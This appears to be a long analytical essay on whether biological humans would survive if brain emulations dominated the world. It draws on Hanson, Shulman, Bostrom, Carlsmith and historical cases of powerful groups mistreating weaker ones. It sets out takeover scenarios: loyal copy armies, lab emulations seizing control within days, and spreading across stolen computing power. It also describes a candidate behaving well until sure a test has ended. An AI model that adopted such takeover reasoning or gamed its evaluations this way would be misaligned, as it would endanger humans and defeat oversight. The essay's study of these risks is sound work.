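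Hanson thinks Shulman underestimates the difficulty because he imagines a mind's values as a small file that every member can carry unchanged. Values may be tangled up with everything else a mind does. As parts of a large system adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Evolution has also long selected for people who are loyal to teams, and Hanson suspects that pushing loyalty much further would reduce something else, such as mental agility.

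Restarting everyone from the same saved state can also put a group at a disadvantage. A copy that spends years on bridge design and another that spends years on tax law can't easily combine what they have learned, because there may be no known way to merge two minds. If the group goes back to one common version, it has to settle for someone fairly good at both jobs, while other groups could hire the best bridge designer and the best tax lawyer.

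Hanson argues that most of the gains Shulman describes are available through property, contracts and trade. An emulation can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including that it will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Farmers have long worked under a similar threat of starvation without being devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other copy families, and applying the same rights within a family would cost little extra.

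Hanson also expects most emulations to be short-lived, but he and Shulman disagree about why a copy would accept deletion. Hanson thinks she would be keeping a bargain she made for herself, while Shulman thinks she would accept it because she believes in the group. Biological humans are probably safer with Hanson's version, because emulations that rely on contracts have a reason to want contracts in general to be honoured, including those with humans. A superorganism can manage its internal affairs without courts, so it would lose less if human property rights collapsed.

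Hanson's reply is convincing about size, but something much smaller than a world government could endanger humans. An army of identical loyal copies would be enough to start the war in Shulman's example, even if none of them could do civilian work such as tax law. Loyalty also matters most in jobs like soldiering and policing, where betrayal does great harm and innovation may matter less. Superorganisms could therefore take over the institutions that use force without taking over the economy.

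Emulations restarted from a saved state would have trouble staying up to date, though. At a speed-up of 1,000, a state saved one calendar week ago is 19 subjective years out of date. A guard restarted from it every day would be perfectly loyal, but would not know about any trick invented since it was saved. The group would have to retrain her and save a new state regularly, and her values could shift a little each time.

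### Using saved states to protect humans

Shulman's method for keeping emulations loyal would work just as well for keeping them kind. If an emulation cares about biological humans when its state is saved, every copy made from that state starts out caring about them. A government could staff its police with such copies and replace each one before it had time to change. It could have one officer for each of the other residents, which would allow extremely detailed supervision. Shulman says a government could use this power to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

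It could also enforce treaties between rivals. Suppose two nations agree not to harm humans, but each fears that the other will cheat, and neither wants foreign inspectors looking around its military sites. Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies from both sides.

1. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects its members from tampering. All of them see the same sensor feeds.
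2. Each member has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation.
3. Other messages have to be short and public, so that inspectors can't smuggle out military secrets in code.
4. After an inspection, the members go back to their saved states and forget what they saw.

No human inspectorate could carry out the last step. An inspector who remembers nothing afterwards can safely visit a weapons laboratory, so countries would have less reason to keep her out. Shulman thought that agreements like this might eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton.

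A treaty would also remove the disadvantage in the example of the two families, because neither falls behind if both give up 5% of their growth to protect humans. If a family with 1% of the total refused to contribute while everyone else did, it would need about 11 years to catch up with the rest combined. Hiding a growing share of the economy for that long would be difficult, since the inspectors may be living 1,000 times faster than humans. A secret weapons programme would be harder to catch in time, because it could succeed long before the cheats had grown large.

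*Superintelligence* (2020), a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a passage in which he writes that such international collaboration could prevent wars and arms races, guarantee everyone a standard of living, and stop the abuse of emulations and other minds. Bostrom adds that the guarantee would require some form of population control, since anyone could otherwise claim more support by making more copies.

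One participant in the reading group proposed giving each copy family one vote and a fixed share of income, regardless of size. Families could then make as many copies as they liked at their own expense. Others asked who would stop a family from abusing or killing its own members, and how families that chose to live comfortably would defend themselves against families that put everything into competing. The proposal seemed to need an authority strong enough to enforce it on everyone, which would again be a singleton.

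Biological humans would get nothing from these arrangements unless the emulations who wrote them wanted to protect humans. Humans could ask for copies of someone they had chosen to be on every inspection team, and would have the best chance of getting this at the start, when they still owned nearly everything. Shulman also thought that if selection ran for long enough before anyone stopped it, the emulations who finally made peace might have inhuman values, which their saved states would then preserve. He therefore recommended selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, so that those who ended the competition would still resemble the people who had started it.

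## Whether one emulated person could be trusted with unchecked power

If a single emulated person, or a copy family that acted as one, controlled everything, they could be kind without losing ground to competitors. But the lives of all biological humans would depend on one person's character, so Shulman's advice to choose the earliest emulations carefully would matter even more. It isn't obvious that anyone's character is good enough, or that it would stay good once nobody could refuse that person anything.

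### Starting with a good person

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes four ways to give a powerful AI acceptable motives (summarized in Danaher 2014, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*). Programmers could write good values into it directly, give it goals that concern only a small part of the world, give it a procedure for working out what people would want, or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it smarter. Bostrom calls the last method augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's summary of the same chapter, gives brain emulations as the example, because they would probably have human desires, at least at the start.

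Augmenting a person spares programmers the work of describing human values. It also lets them start with far more evidence about character than anyone has about a new AI. A 50-year-old candidate, for example, has former colleagues and an ex-husband who can be interviewed, and a long record of how she treated people who could do nothing for her.

Her character would have to survive the increase in ability, though. A member of the reading group pointed out that brain injuries can change people's characters dramatically, and feared that extra abilities might upset the processes by which a mind controls itself. This commenter thought that an engineered AI might be safer to enhance after years of testing, because engineers could trace its values and safeguards. That is a good reason not to tamper with the brain. But an emulation can gain enormous power just by running faster and in more copies,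 neither of which changes how it thinks. A cautious project would add only those. (It would still have to deal with centuries of drift, perhaps by regularly replacing her with a copy from an early saved state.)

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare picking the person to emulate to choosing "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They would look for someone happy, charitable and averse to conflict, who cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in status or control over others. Candidates would have to be between 21 and 65. They would reject anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder.

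Volunteers from all over the world would first write a short essay on why they wanted to be uploaded. Those who met the basic requirements would then take personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make rather long and tedious to put off the half-hearted. The finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could see how they behaved outside the application process.

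This screening would probably catch many unsuitable people. But the tedious tests could backfire, because someone who badly wants to rule the world will put up with them. The shared house is also very unlike the job, because finalists would live among people who could send them home. The researchers would therefore learn how each finalist behaved when others had power over her.

Even good screening leaves some risk. Suppose 20% of applicants would eventually abuse total power, and the screening passes 80% of the trustworthy applicants but only 20% of the others. About 6% of those who pass would abuse it. The researchers couldn't check these figures, because nobody has ever held such power.

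Emulation would allow a better test of a candidate's character than sharing a house with her. Researchers could run a copy of her in a simulated world where she seemed to have complete control, and see how she treated the people in it over a subjective century. A clever candidate would know that such tests existed and might behave well until she was sure the test had finished. If she never felt sure, she might behave well indefinitely, which would be as good for biological humans as if she were trustworthy.

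Feygin and colleagues don't rely on selection alone. They would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one went rogue. They also say that if the emulation would have unlimited power, we should ask whether the project is worth the risk.

### Would good behaviour survive without the law?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, argues in *3. Uploading* that no emulated person should have superhuman power. He thinks it is a dangerous mistake to assume that people want what is good for humanity just because they have human values. Stalin, for example, had human desires, but they did not benefit the citizens of Russia. Wanting food, safety and respect for yourself is very different from wanting them for someone else. Dearnaley considers the second desire, love, unusual enough to have its own name.

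Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness. But societies still need locks and police, and police can only restrain people whose abilities are roughly ordinary. A psychopath with even slightly superhuman abilities would be like an evil genius from fiction. He thinks even a very moral person would risk becoming a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat".

We can't infer much about the average person from the existence of locks. If a town of 10,000 people has 100 burglars, everyone needs locks, although 99% of residents would never break into a house. The existence of police is therefore a good argument against giving power to a random person, but a weaker one against giving it to someone carefully selected. Dearnaley's worry about moral people is harder to answer, because a careful project would select exactly those people, and they might feel entitled to run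 everybody's life when nobody could stop them.

Biological humans could survive under a ruler who has some self-interest. An emulated person with unchecked power could give her friends the best planets and micromanage everyone else's lives without killing anyone. Dearnaley's standard for trust is stricter. He would trust only a mind with no self-interest at all, and he says that even extremely good parents fall short of that.

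Keeping a selfish ruler happy might take few resources, since software can provide any number of virtual palaces and servants. Dearnaley doesn't believe this would be enough. Rulers also want security, obedience and admiration, so they impose their will on other people, in the physical world as well as in virtual ones. A ruler who wants admiration has some reason to keep her human admirers alive, but other emulations, which can think much faster than humans, could admire her too.

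He proposes a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation. He therefore thinks we would have to make AI safe before we could safely upload anyone, which is the reverse of the usual hope. A commenter suggested editing and monitoring an emulation in a laboratory until it was safe, and admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human-like mind. Editing her would also discard much of the evidence for trusting her, because her record of good behaviour comes from her unedited brain.

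### Wasting the future and killing people

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith takes an argument usually made about AI and applies it to humans. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An AI that had all of them except our dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated for ever. Two sets of values can agree on almost every ordinary choice and still disagree completely about the best use of a galaxy.

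Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all stop at the same stations between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But if people took their principles to extremes, some would fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and others would spend eternity singing hymns.

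Carlsmith asks why small differences in values would be disastrous in a very powerful AI but not in a very powerful person. Some of his friends think a future of one perfect experience repeated endlessly would be fine. People might come to agree if they all thought about it long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Someone who fully accepted that small differences in values are disastrous would trust only her present self, since a good book might change her values slightly by tomorrow. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than the AI in Yudkowsky's examples, both in making the future a nice place and in not killing everyone.

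Keeping humanity alive and using the universe well are separate achievements. A ruler might leave Earth alone and turn every other planet she can reach into concert halls for her favourite piano piece. By most people's standards, she would have wasted nearly everything, but biological humans would still be alive. Another ruler might build a magnificent civilisation of happy emulations and kill the last biological humans to make room for it. Many philosophers would prefer the second future, although only the first preserves humanity. The fragility argument is mostly about waste, so someone can accept it and still expect an emulated person to let humans live.

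Waste can lead to killing if the ruler cares about only one goal. If she only wants as many concert halls as possible, she will eventually want Earth's materials too. Ordinary people care about other things, which would stop them from killing, but a few have values that could favour it. Carlsmith contrasts classical utilitarians, who want happiness to exceed suffering by as much as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. Both would support the same hospital, but with unlimited power the negative utilitarian might aim for a universe without life, because then nobody would suffer.

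Choosing a compassionate person wouldn't rule this out. A negative utilitarian could be gentle and charitable, hate the sight of pain, and do very well in the shared house. Many negative utilitarians would be appalled at the idea of acting on their view, but selectors would have to ask about it directly and hope for an honest answer.

Believing that values are fragile could also make a ruler more dangerous. If she thought any successor with slightly different values would ruin the future, she would have a strong reason never to give up power. She might also see biological humans as a threat, since they could build a rival. AI safety researchers, the people Feygin and colleagues would like to upload, are more likely than most people to believe that values are fragile.

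Carlsmith concludes that the trouble comes partly from the concentration of power, not just from values. People already live among others whose values differ from theirs, but checks and balances mean they don't have to trust those others with absolute power. A commenter similarly argues that population growth constantly adds people who don't share our values without making life noticeably more dangerous. Carlsmith adds that dividing power isn't enough, because some of those who hold it must also care about the weak.

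### What experiments on power have found

Power might also change a person's values or weaken her self-control. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay people in the same room.

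By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points and make the follower lose 60. The researchers increased some leaders' power by giving them three followers, who split the loss. They gave others a more lucrative choice, an extra 150 points for the leader with a total loss of 180. They estimated how likely leaders were to make either of the selfish choices.

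| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options, including the most selfish | 59% | 78% |

Their second experiment followed 168 student leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this to the whole group. They randomly picked 72 leaders to receive two more followers after five decisions and the more lucrative selfish option after ten. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 81% of those given more power took a selfish option at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of the rest.

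The students had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as everyone else. This suggests that a questionnaire may not identify a ruler whom power would not corrupt.

It is less clear whether power changed what the leaders cared about. In the second experiment, taking 50 extra points left a single follower with 10 points instead of 70, but left each of three followers with 50. The more powerful leader got the same money and hurt each person much less, so she may simply have felt she was doing less harm. The later option also tripled the extra money. The experiments show that people behave worse when they have more to gain and can spread the harm across more people, which is a good reason to worry about a ruler who could take a little from eight billion people. Killing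 them is different, because each victim loses everything no matter how many victims there are.

Bendahan and colleagues found that power made student leaders with high testosterone more selfish than it made those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposes that this happens because power feeds a sense of entitlement, particularly in people with high testosterone. An emulation has no glands, so somebody would have to decide how much of the hormone to simulate, and might be tempted to reduce it. But the researchers measured the students' natural levels and didn't alter them, so their result doesn't show that lowering testosterone would help.

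DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?*. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they studied moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and the others less alert.

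If that is right, power would make a well-chosen ruler better, and selection would be much more promising than the Swiss results suggest. Both findings may be true, since moral identity and honesty are different traits. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of their own power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control over other people's money. Bendahan and colleagues warn that remembering or imagining power isn't the same as having it, and that such exercises can lead participants to act as they think the researchers expect.

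Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two parts of a leader's power and found that having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, says that power usually creates a sense of entitlement but doesn't always have bad effects. It suggests that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they were already like.

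None of these experiments comes close to testing whether someone would kill. The leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average, and many decent people might take a few more dollars from a fellow student. The leaders also still lived in a society with police. But they had power for only a single session, with no flatterers and no years to get used to having their own way. At best, the experiments show that a person's stated principles poorly predict how she will act when she can profit from breaking them.

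### Rulers whom nobody could stop

The historical evidence involves much higher stakes. Dearnaley says that almost no autocrats have been anything like well aligned with their citizens' well-being, but he admits that they may be a biased sample. Most people who seized a country wanted power badly and were willing to hurt others to get it. Feygin and colleagues' project would try to reject such people.

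Hereditary rulers are a fairer comparison, because they got power by birth. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, and his reign brought limits on child labour and votes for all adult men. From 1885 he was also the sole ruler of the Congo Free State, which he never visited. His agents forced people there to gather rubber by taking hostages, mutilating and killing. Historians disagree about how many people died, but the number was probably in the millions. Leopold's character was presumably the same in both countries, but the Congolese, unlike the Belgians, could not restrain him and were not people he thought of as his own. Biological humans under an emulated ruler could be in the same position as the Congolese.

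Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan at 16, is a much more encouraging example. He voluntarily gave up most of his power and abdicated in 2006, before the country held its first parliamentary elections. He is at least one exception among absolute rulers to Dearnaley's claim that dictators basically never retire. But his government also drove out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents in the early 1990s, which shows that a ruler can be generous to the people he considers his subjects and still have a narrow idea of who they are.

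An emulation in control would lack one common motive for killing, the fear of being overthrown. Human rulers depend on generals, officials and police, any of whom might turn on them, so they often kill possible rivals. According to Dearnaley, they also can't safely retire once they have made enough enemies. A ruler whom nobody could stop would have no need for purges and could safely be merciful.

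But dependence on others protects people as well. A human ruler who orders a massacre needs thousands of helpers, and some may refuse, warn the victims or turn on him. An emulation could use copies of herself, who would probably agree with her. Human rulers also die, as Stalin did in 1953, but an emulation with backups could stay in power for as long as she wanted.

Rulers can also kill people without meaning to. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so the state took grain based on invented figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Copies of an emulated ruler might be less afraid of telling her the truth, but they could share her mistakes. She might also lose interest in a policy before she could see whether it worked, because at a speed-up of 1,000, a four-month growing season would last 333 subjective years.

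### How the wrong person could end up in control

All this assumes that someone would choose whom to scan based on trustworthiness, but employers or governments might scan whoever was most useful. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld draws on Hanson's work to predict what such people would be like. Productive workers tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and intelligent people tend to be more patient, cooperative and law-abiding. Most emulations might be copies of people aged around 50, who are less likely than the young to support war. So an employer who selected only for usefulness might still end up with fairly trustworthy people.

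Oesterheld also describes how the choice could go wrong. Children might adapt better to life as emulations, which would give an advantage to countries ruthless enough to scan them. It would also favour the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic themselves. An emulation who could switch off her own pain might come to care less about other people's suffering. He considers all these predictions very uncertain, and wouldn't let them change his estimates by more than a few percentage points.

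A sudden breakthrough could leave no time for careful selection. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them might also help, because there could then be more emulations from the start.

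Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, examined the timing in more detail by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Emulation needs powerful computers, good scanning and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. In 56% of the futures, powerful enough computers arrived last. In those futures, the first human emulation would cost between a million and a billion dollars to run, and emulations of smaller animals would have given plenty of warning.

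Neuroscience came last in 35% of the futures. A breakthrough could then surprise everyone after decades of apparent failure. Computers would already be cheap, so the first successful laboratory might immediately run a great many emulations, or a few very fast ones. In some of these futures, a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations, and in the most extreme ones for more than ten million billion. Scanning came last in the remaining 8%, and laboratories might then have to make all their emulations from only a few brains. Sandberg guessed many of the inputs and warns readers not to take the results too seriously, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

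A short lead could be enough for emulations to take control of the world. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of one researcher at 1,000 times human speed, they would do about 82,000 years of work in three calendar days. They might gain control before anyone outside the laboratory knew they existed, which would put whoever had volunteered for the scan in charge.

An emulated person couldn't gain unchecked power with today's hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or between $175 million and $700 million a year. But chips keep getting cheaper while neuroscience lags behind, so a late breakthrough in neuroscience would lead to emulations more suddenly than an early one.

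Theft is another danger, even if the original choice was excellent. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", but also to have many ways of preventing it. He thinks they could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes, so they would have many backups to guard, and a thief would need only one. If thieves stole the chosen ruler before she had control, they could restart or edit her until she agreed to help them. They might then gain control through someone the public had good reason to trust.

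A thief would also need computers to run her on. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore pay particular attention to whether people can steal computing power. Emulation seems comparatively safe to them if owners can protect their machines. But if attackers can easily take over other people's computers, one emulation could spread across the world's hardware without paying for any of it, and the balance of power between countries could change quickly.

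The same question affects whether researchers should publish their methods. If computers are secure, openness would let many groups make emulations at about the same time, so no single person would get far ahead. If computers aren't secure, openness could give thieves the software they need. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. Their proposal covers scientific methods and software, so a project could publish both and still keep the scan of its chosen person secret.

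## How dominant groups have treated those they did not need

Nobody has seen emulations in power, so people on every side of this argument turn to history. Hanson cites retirees, Christiano cows and Bostrom horses. In each case, one group could do more or less what it liked with another, and the results ranged from comfortable pensions for retirees to the slaughter of horses for dog food.

### Retirees and other people with legal claims

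Retirees have done well. The United States has paid monthly Social Security pensions since January 1940. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, which is 80,000 times the millionth in Christiano's argument. Hanson says retirees own a lot, work little and would lose a fight, like biological humans in an emulation economy. But retirees have votes that matter, which biological humans under emulation control would not. Most workers also have retired parents, and nearly all hope to retire themselves.

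Even retirees' savings aren't completely safe. In 2008, Argentina's government took over the country's private pension funds, which held roughly $25 billion for more than nine million savers. From 2010, Hungary's government told about three million savers that they would earn no further state pension if they kept their private accounts, and about 97% gave the accounts up. In both countries, savers got a claim on the state pension in exchange, and they could vote against any government that failed to pay it.

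A 1960 US Supreme Court case is closer to what biological humans should worry about. Ephram Nestor had moved from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. It also stopped his pension, under a law that applied only to people deported on certain grounds. The court upheld the law five to four and ruled that workers have no property right in their future benefits. Few other retirees had reason to be alarmed, because the law affected hardly any of them. Emulated retirees could be just as unconcerned about a law that applied only to people with biological bodies.

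Humans might also hope to be safe as owners. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan compared humans to the shareholders of General Motors, who own the company without assembling any cars. He was writing about docile emulations, but when General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, its shareholders lost everything, as shareholders usually do in a bankruptcy. Its bondholders had lent about $27 billion and received 10% of the new company, while a trust for retired workers' health care, with a claim of about $20 billion, received 17.5%. The retirees had a strong union behind them and the government was running the rescue, so political allies seem to have mattered as much as the size of the claim.

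### Prosperous minorities

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argued that rich people felt safe among the poor for most of history. That is probably true of landowners who could call on the courts and the army. Rich minorities without that support have often fared much worse.

In August 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They made up less than 1% of the population but ran much of Uganda's trade and industry. At least 50,000 left, with about £50 each, and Amin gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters. The prospect of economic damage didn't stop him, and the economy suffered badly. Nearly all the Asians survived, because Britain, Canada, India and other countries took them in. Biological humans would have no other country to go to if emulations controlled the whole world.

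About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, also less than 1% of the population. Most were citizens who used the same courts and banks as everyone else, and many had married non-Jews, so they had much of the integration that Hanson recommends. The Nazis removed their rights one law at a time. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews to register any property worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks, which made it easier to confiscate later. More than half of Germany's Jews fled abroad, but the Nazis murdered at least 160,000, including some who had fled to countries that Germany later occupied.

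Nazi propaganda stirred up resentment of Jewish wealth, but the Nazis' hatred of Jews went far beyond that. Germany would have lost nothing by letting the Jews live, so being easy to spare does not protect people from someone who hates them. Emulations would have no such tradition of hatred towards biological humans, at least at first. The case supports Hanson's view of personal ties, since most of the Jews who survived openly inside Germany were married to non-Jews. But those marriages protected spouses and children, and did very little for Jews in general.

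### Two peoples on land that others wanted

In California, the newcomers mostly wanted the land. The non-native population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852, roughly doubling every year. Blakemore reports in History.com that the native population fell from around 150,000 to 30,000 by 1873. The historian Benjamin Madley told Newsweek that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 native people from 1846 to 1873, and probably many more. Another estimate is that at least 4,500 were killed from 1849 to 1870. Madley found that Californians openly and repeatedly said they wanted to be rid of native people. The state spent about $1.7 million on the killing, and Congress later repaid much of it.

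Even 16,000 killings would account for only 13% of the fall in population. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused most of the rest, as miners ruined salmon rivers and settlers took the land where people had hunted and gathered acorns. Most of the decline required no plan to exterminate anyone. Emulations could likewise kill billions of people just by taking the farmland and warming the planet.

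Native Californians had almost no legal standing. Under an 1850 state law, no court could convict a white man on the testimony of an Indian. Federal officials negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved about 7% of the state for native peoples, but the Senate rejected them in 1852 and kept them secret until 1905.

Blakemore notes that California now has the largest Native American population of any state, with 109 federally recognised tribes. A people can therefore survive a catastrophe that kills most of its members. If humanity lost the same 80%, more than six billion people would die, but the outcome would still pass a test that required only that biological humans exist.

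Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to contact isolated Indigenous groups only in emergencies. Before then, government agents left gifts in the forest to draw these groups into contact, and flu and measles often killed half of a group or more within a few years. Agents who had watched this happen persuaded the government to stop. Its Indigenous agency, Funai, now tries to confirm where isolated groups live and keeps outsiders off their land. It has about 114 reports of such groups and has confirmed 28. The Javari Valley, which has more of them than anywhere else, covers 85,000 square kilometres, or 1% of Brazil.

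The policy doesn't always work. Ranchers and land-grabbers killed nearly all of one small Indigenous group in the western Amazon before Funai found the last survivor. He refused all contact and lived alone for about 26 years, until he died in 2022. Funai protected 80 square kilometres of land for him. Protection also weakens when a government loses interest and stops paying for guards, because loggers and miners soon notice.

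Brazil differs from California in several ways. Its 1988 constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' right to their traditional lands. The isolated groups are small and live far from roads, so others give up little by leaving them alone. Brazil also came under pressure from abroad after a 1967 government inquiry documented murder and torture by the agency that was supposed to protect Indigenous people, and foreign newspapers reported the findings. California's settlers faced no similar pressure, and the one outside power that could have restrained them was funding them. Attitudes had also changed a great deal in the 140 years between the two cases. Because these differences occurred together, two cases can't show which of them mattered most.

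Emulations could easily adopt a no-contact policy, since they would mostly live in their own cities. The policy would protect humans less well than it protects people in the Javari Valley, who can feed themselves. Eight billion people depend on fertiliser, fuel and electricity, and many would starve if emulations took over the factories and left everyone alone.

### What happened to horses

Bostrom uses horses as an example of workers who are no longer needed. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by the blog Afflictor, he writes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue.

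His second figure looks too low. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 7 million in 1951 and about 3.3 million in 1958. Slaughter also explains less of the fall than Csorba's percentage suggests. Csorba says that from 1948 to 1958, the number killed for animal food averaged about 40% of the number that "disappeared" from farms. But "disappeared" refers only to the yearly drop in the total, which leaves out every horse that died and was replaced by a foal.

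From 1940 to 1958 the total fell by 11.1 million, while inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million. Suppose horses live for 25 years and their ages in 1940 were evenly spread. If farmers had stopped breeding them and slaughtered none, old age alone would have reduced 14.5 million animals to about 4 million by 1958. Farmers did breed some foals, so slaughter and early deaths must have contributed, but much of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses.

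A decline of that kind would barely affect biological humans during the decade-long test. Even if nobody had another baby, more than nine in ten people would still be alive at the end. Humans also decide for themselves whether to have children, and they can own the food they eat. Horses, by contrast, were property, and feeding them took about a quarter of American cropland at the peak, so farmers gained a lot by giving them up.

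The horses' long record of usefulness didn't protect them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that the number of horses per person in England, and later the United States, had held steady or risen through 600 years of technological change. Predictions of their demise had failed repeatedly before engines arrived that could do nearly all of their work. Humans have an even longer record of staying employed, and emulations could end it in the same way.

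But horses have recovered since. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* counted 6.65 million in the United States in 2023. People now keep them mainly for sport, recreation and therapy, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), which attributes this partly to people's affection for them. Horses that people enjoyed did well even while farm horses were disappearing. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s.

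Only 1.23% of Maryland's households own a horse, yet the state has about 94,000 horses. Members of Maryland horse associations spend an average of about $19,000 a year on each horse they keep for recreation. Evidently, a small minority can sustain a population of another species if it is fond enough of the animals and free to spend its own money. A few devoted copy families might support biological humans in the same way, as long as other emulations let them.

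If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, is less comforting. It argues that far fewer horses would have survived if people had been able to buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more convenient and more loving. Emulations would have a similar substitute for human company in other emulations, which could tell the same jokes and remember the same songs. They would also answer at once, while a human's answer would seem to an emulation to take several hours.

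### Why both sides cite animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and probably at least as many farmed fish. Many of these animals live in crowded sheds or tanks. Most people who buy the meat are decent by ordinary standards and would hate to hurt an animal themselves. Pessimists conclude that human morality allows enormous harm to the weak for a modest benefit.

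Optimists can point out that governments have formally protected about 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters, much of it to protect wildlife. People have also rescued species that were no use to them. In 1981, researchers counted only about 250 mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Guards, vets and tourism income have since helped the total, including those in a nearby forest, to pass 1,000. This recovery complicates Bostrom's comparison, reported in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, between humans, who dominate the planet, and gorillas, fellow primates who are close to annihilation. Although gorillas became endangered mainly because people wanted their forests and meat, mountain gorillas are recovering because other people chose to save them.

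Both sides are right about the evidence they cite. Farmed animals suffer because they are useful to people. Emulations would not need humans for meat, although they might want to scan a few more human brains. Wild animals are the better comparison, since people mostly want the land they live on. People have treated wild animals with mixed results. They have set aside protected areas, but these tend to be on high, steep or remote land, where people give up the least by protecting it. Wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, and nearly all the rest are people and livestock.

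Humans would have a great advantage over animals, because they could tell emulations exactly what was hurting them, in a language the emulations grew up speaking. But Native Californians could also explain what was hurting them, and many settlers either didn't listen or didn't care.

### How far people's moral concern reaches

Psychologists have measured which beings people care about, and call this measure moral expansiveness. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes it as a matter of degree, running from basic moral rights to deep personal obligations. Adults' answers follow a stable pattern. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that family, friends and members of one's own group are at the centre of concern, members of other groups are further out, animals and nature are at the edge, and villains get no concern. Emulations could place biological humans in any of these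 positions. An emulation might see them as family in its first week and as foreigners a year later, or as villains if they tried to switch it off.

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 176 ordinary adults with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Both groups of altruists extended moral concern further than the ordinary adults did. But the effective altruists were also more willing to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many, which could put eight billion biological humans at risk in a world with trillions of emulations. The organ donors look like safer candidates for scanning. They also scored higher than both other groups on one measure of group loyalty, so being loyal to one's own group evidently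 doesn't rule out making sacrifices for strangers.

A person's society may also matter. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covers 36 countries, found smaller circles of concern where people trusted each other less, saw society as breaking down, or perceived more economic inequality. These are only correlations, but emulations paid just enough to cover their electricity would see extreme inequality between themselves and humans who lived well without working.

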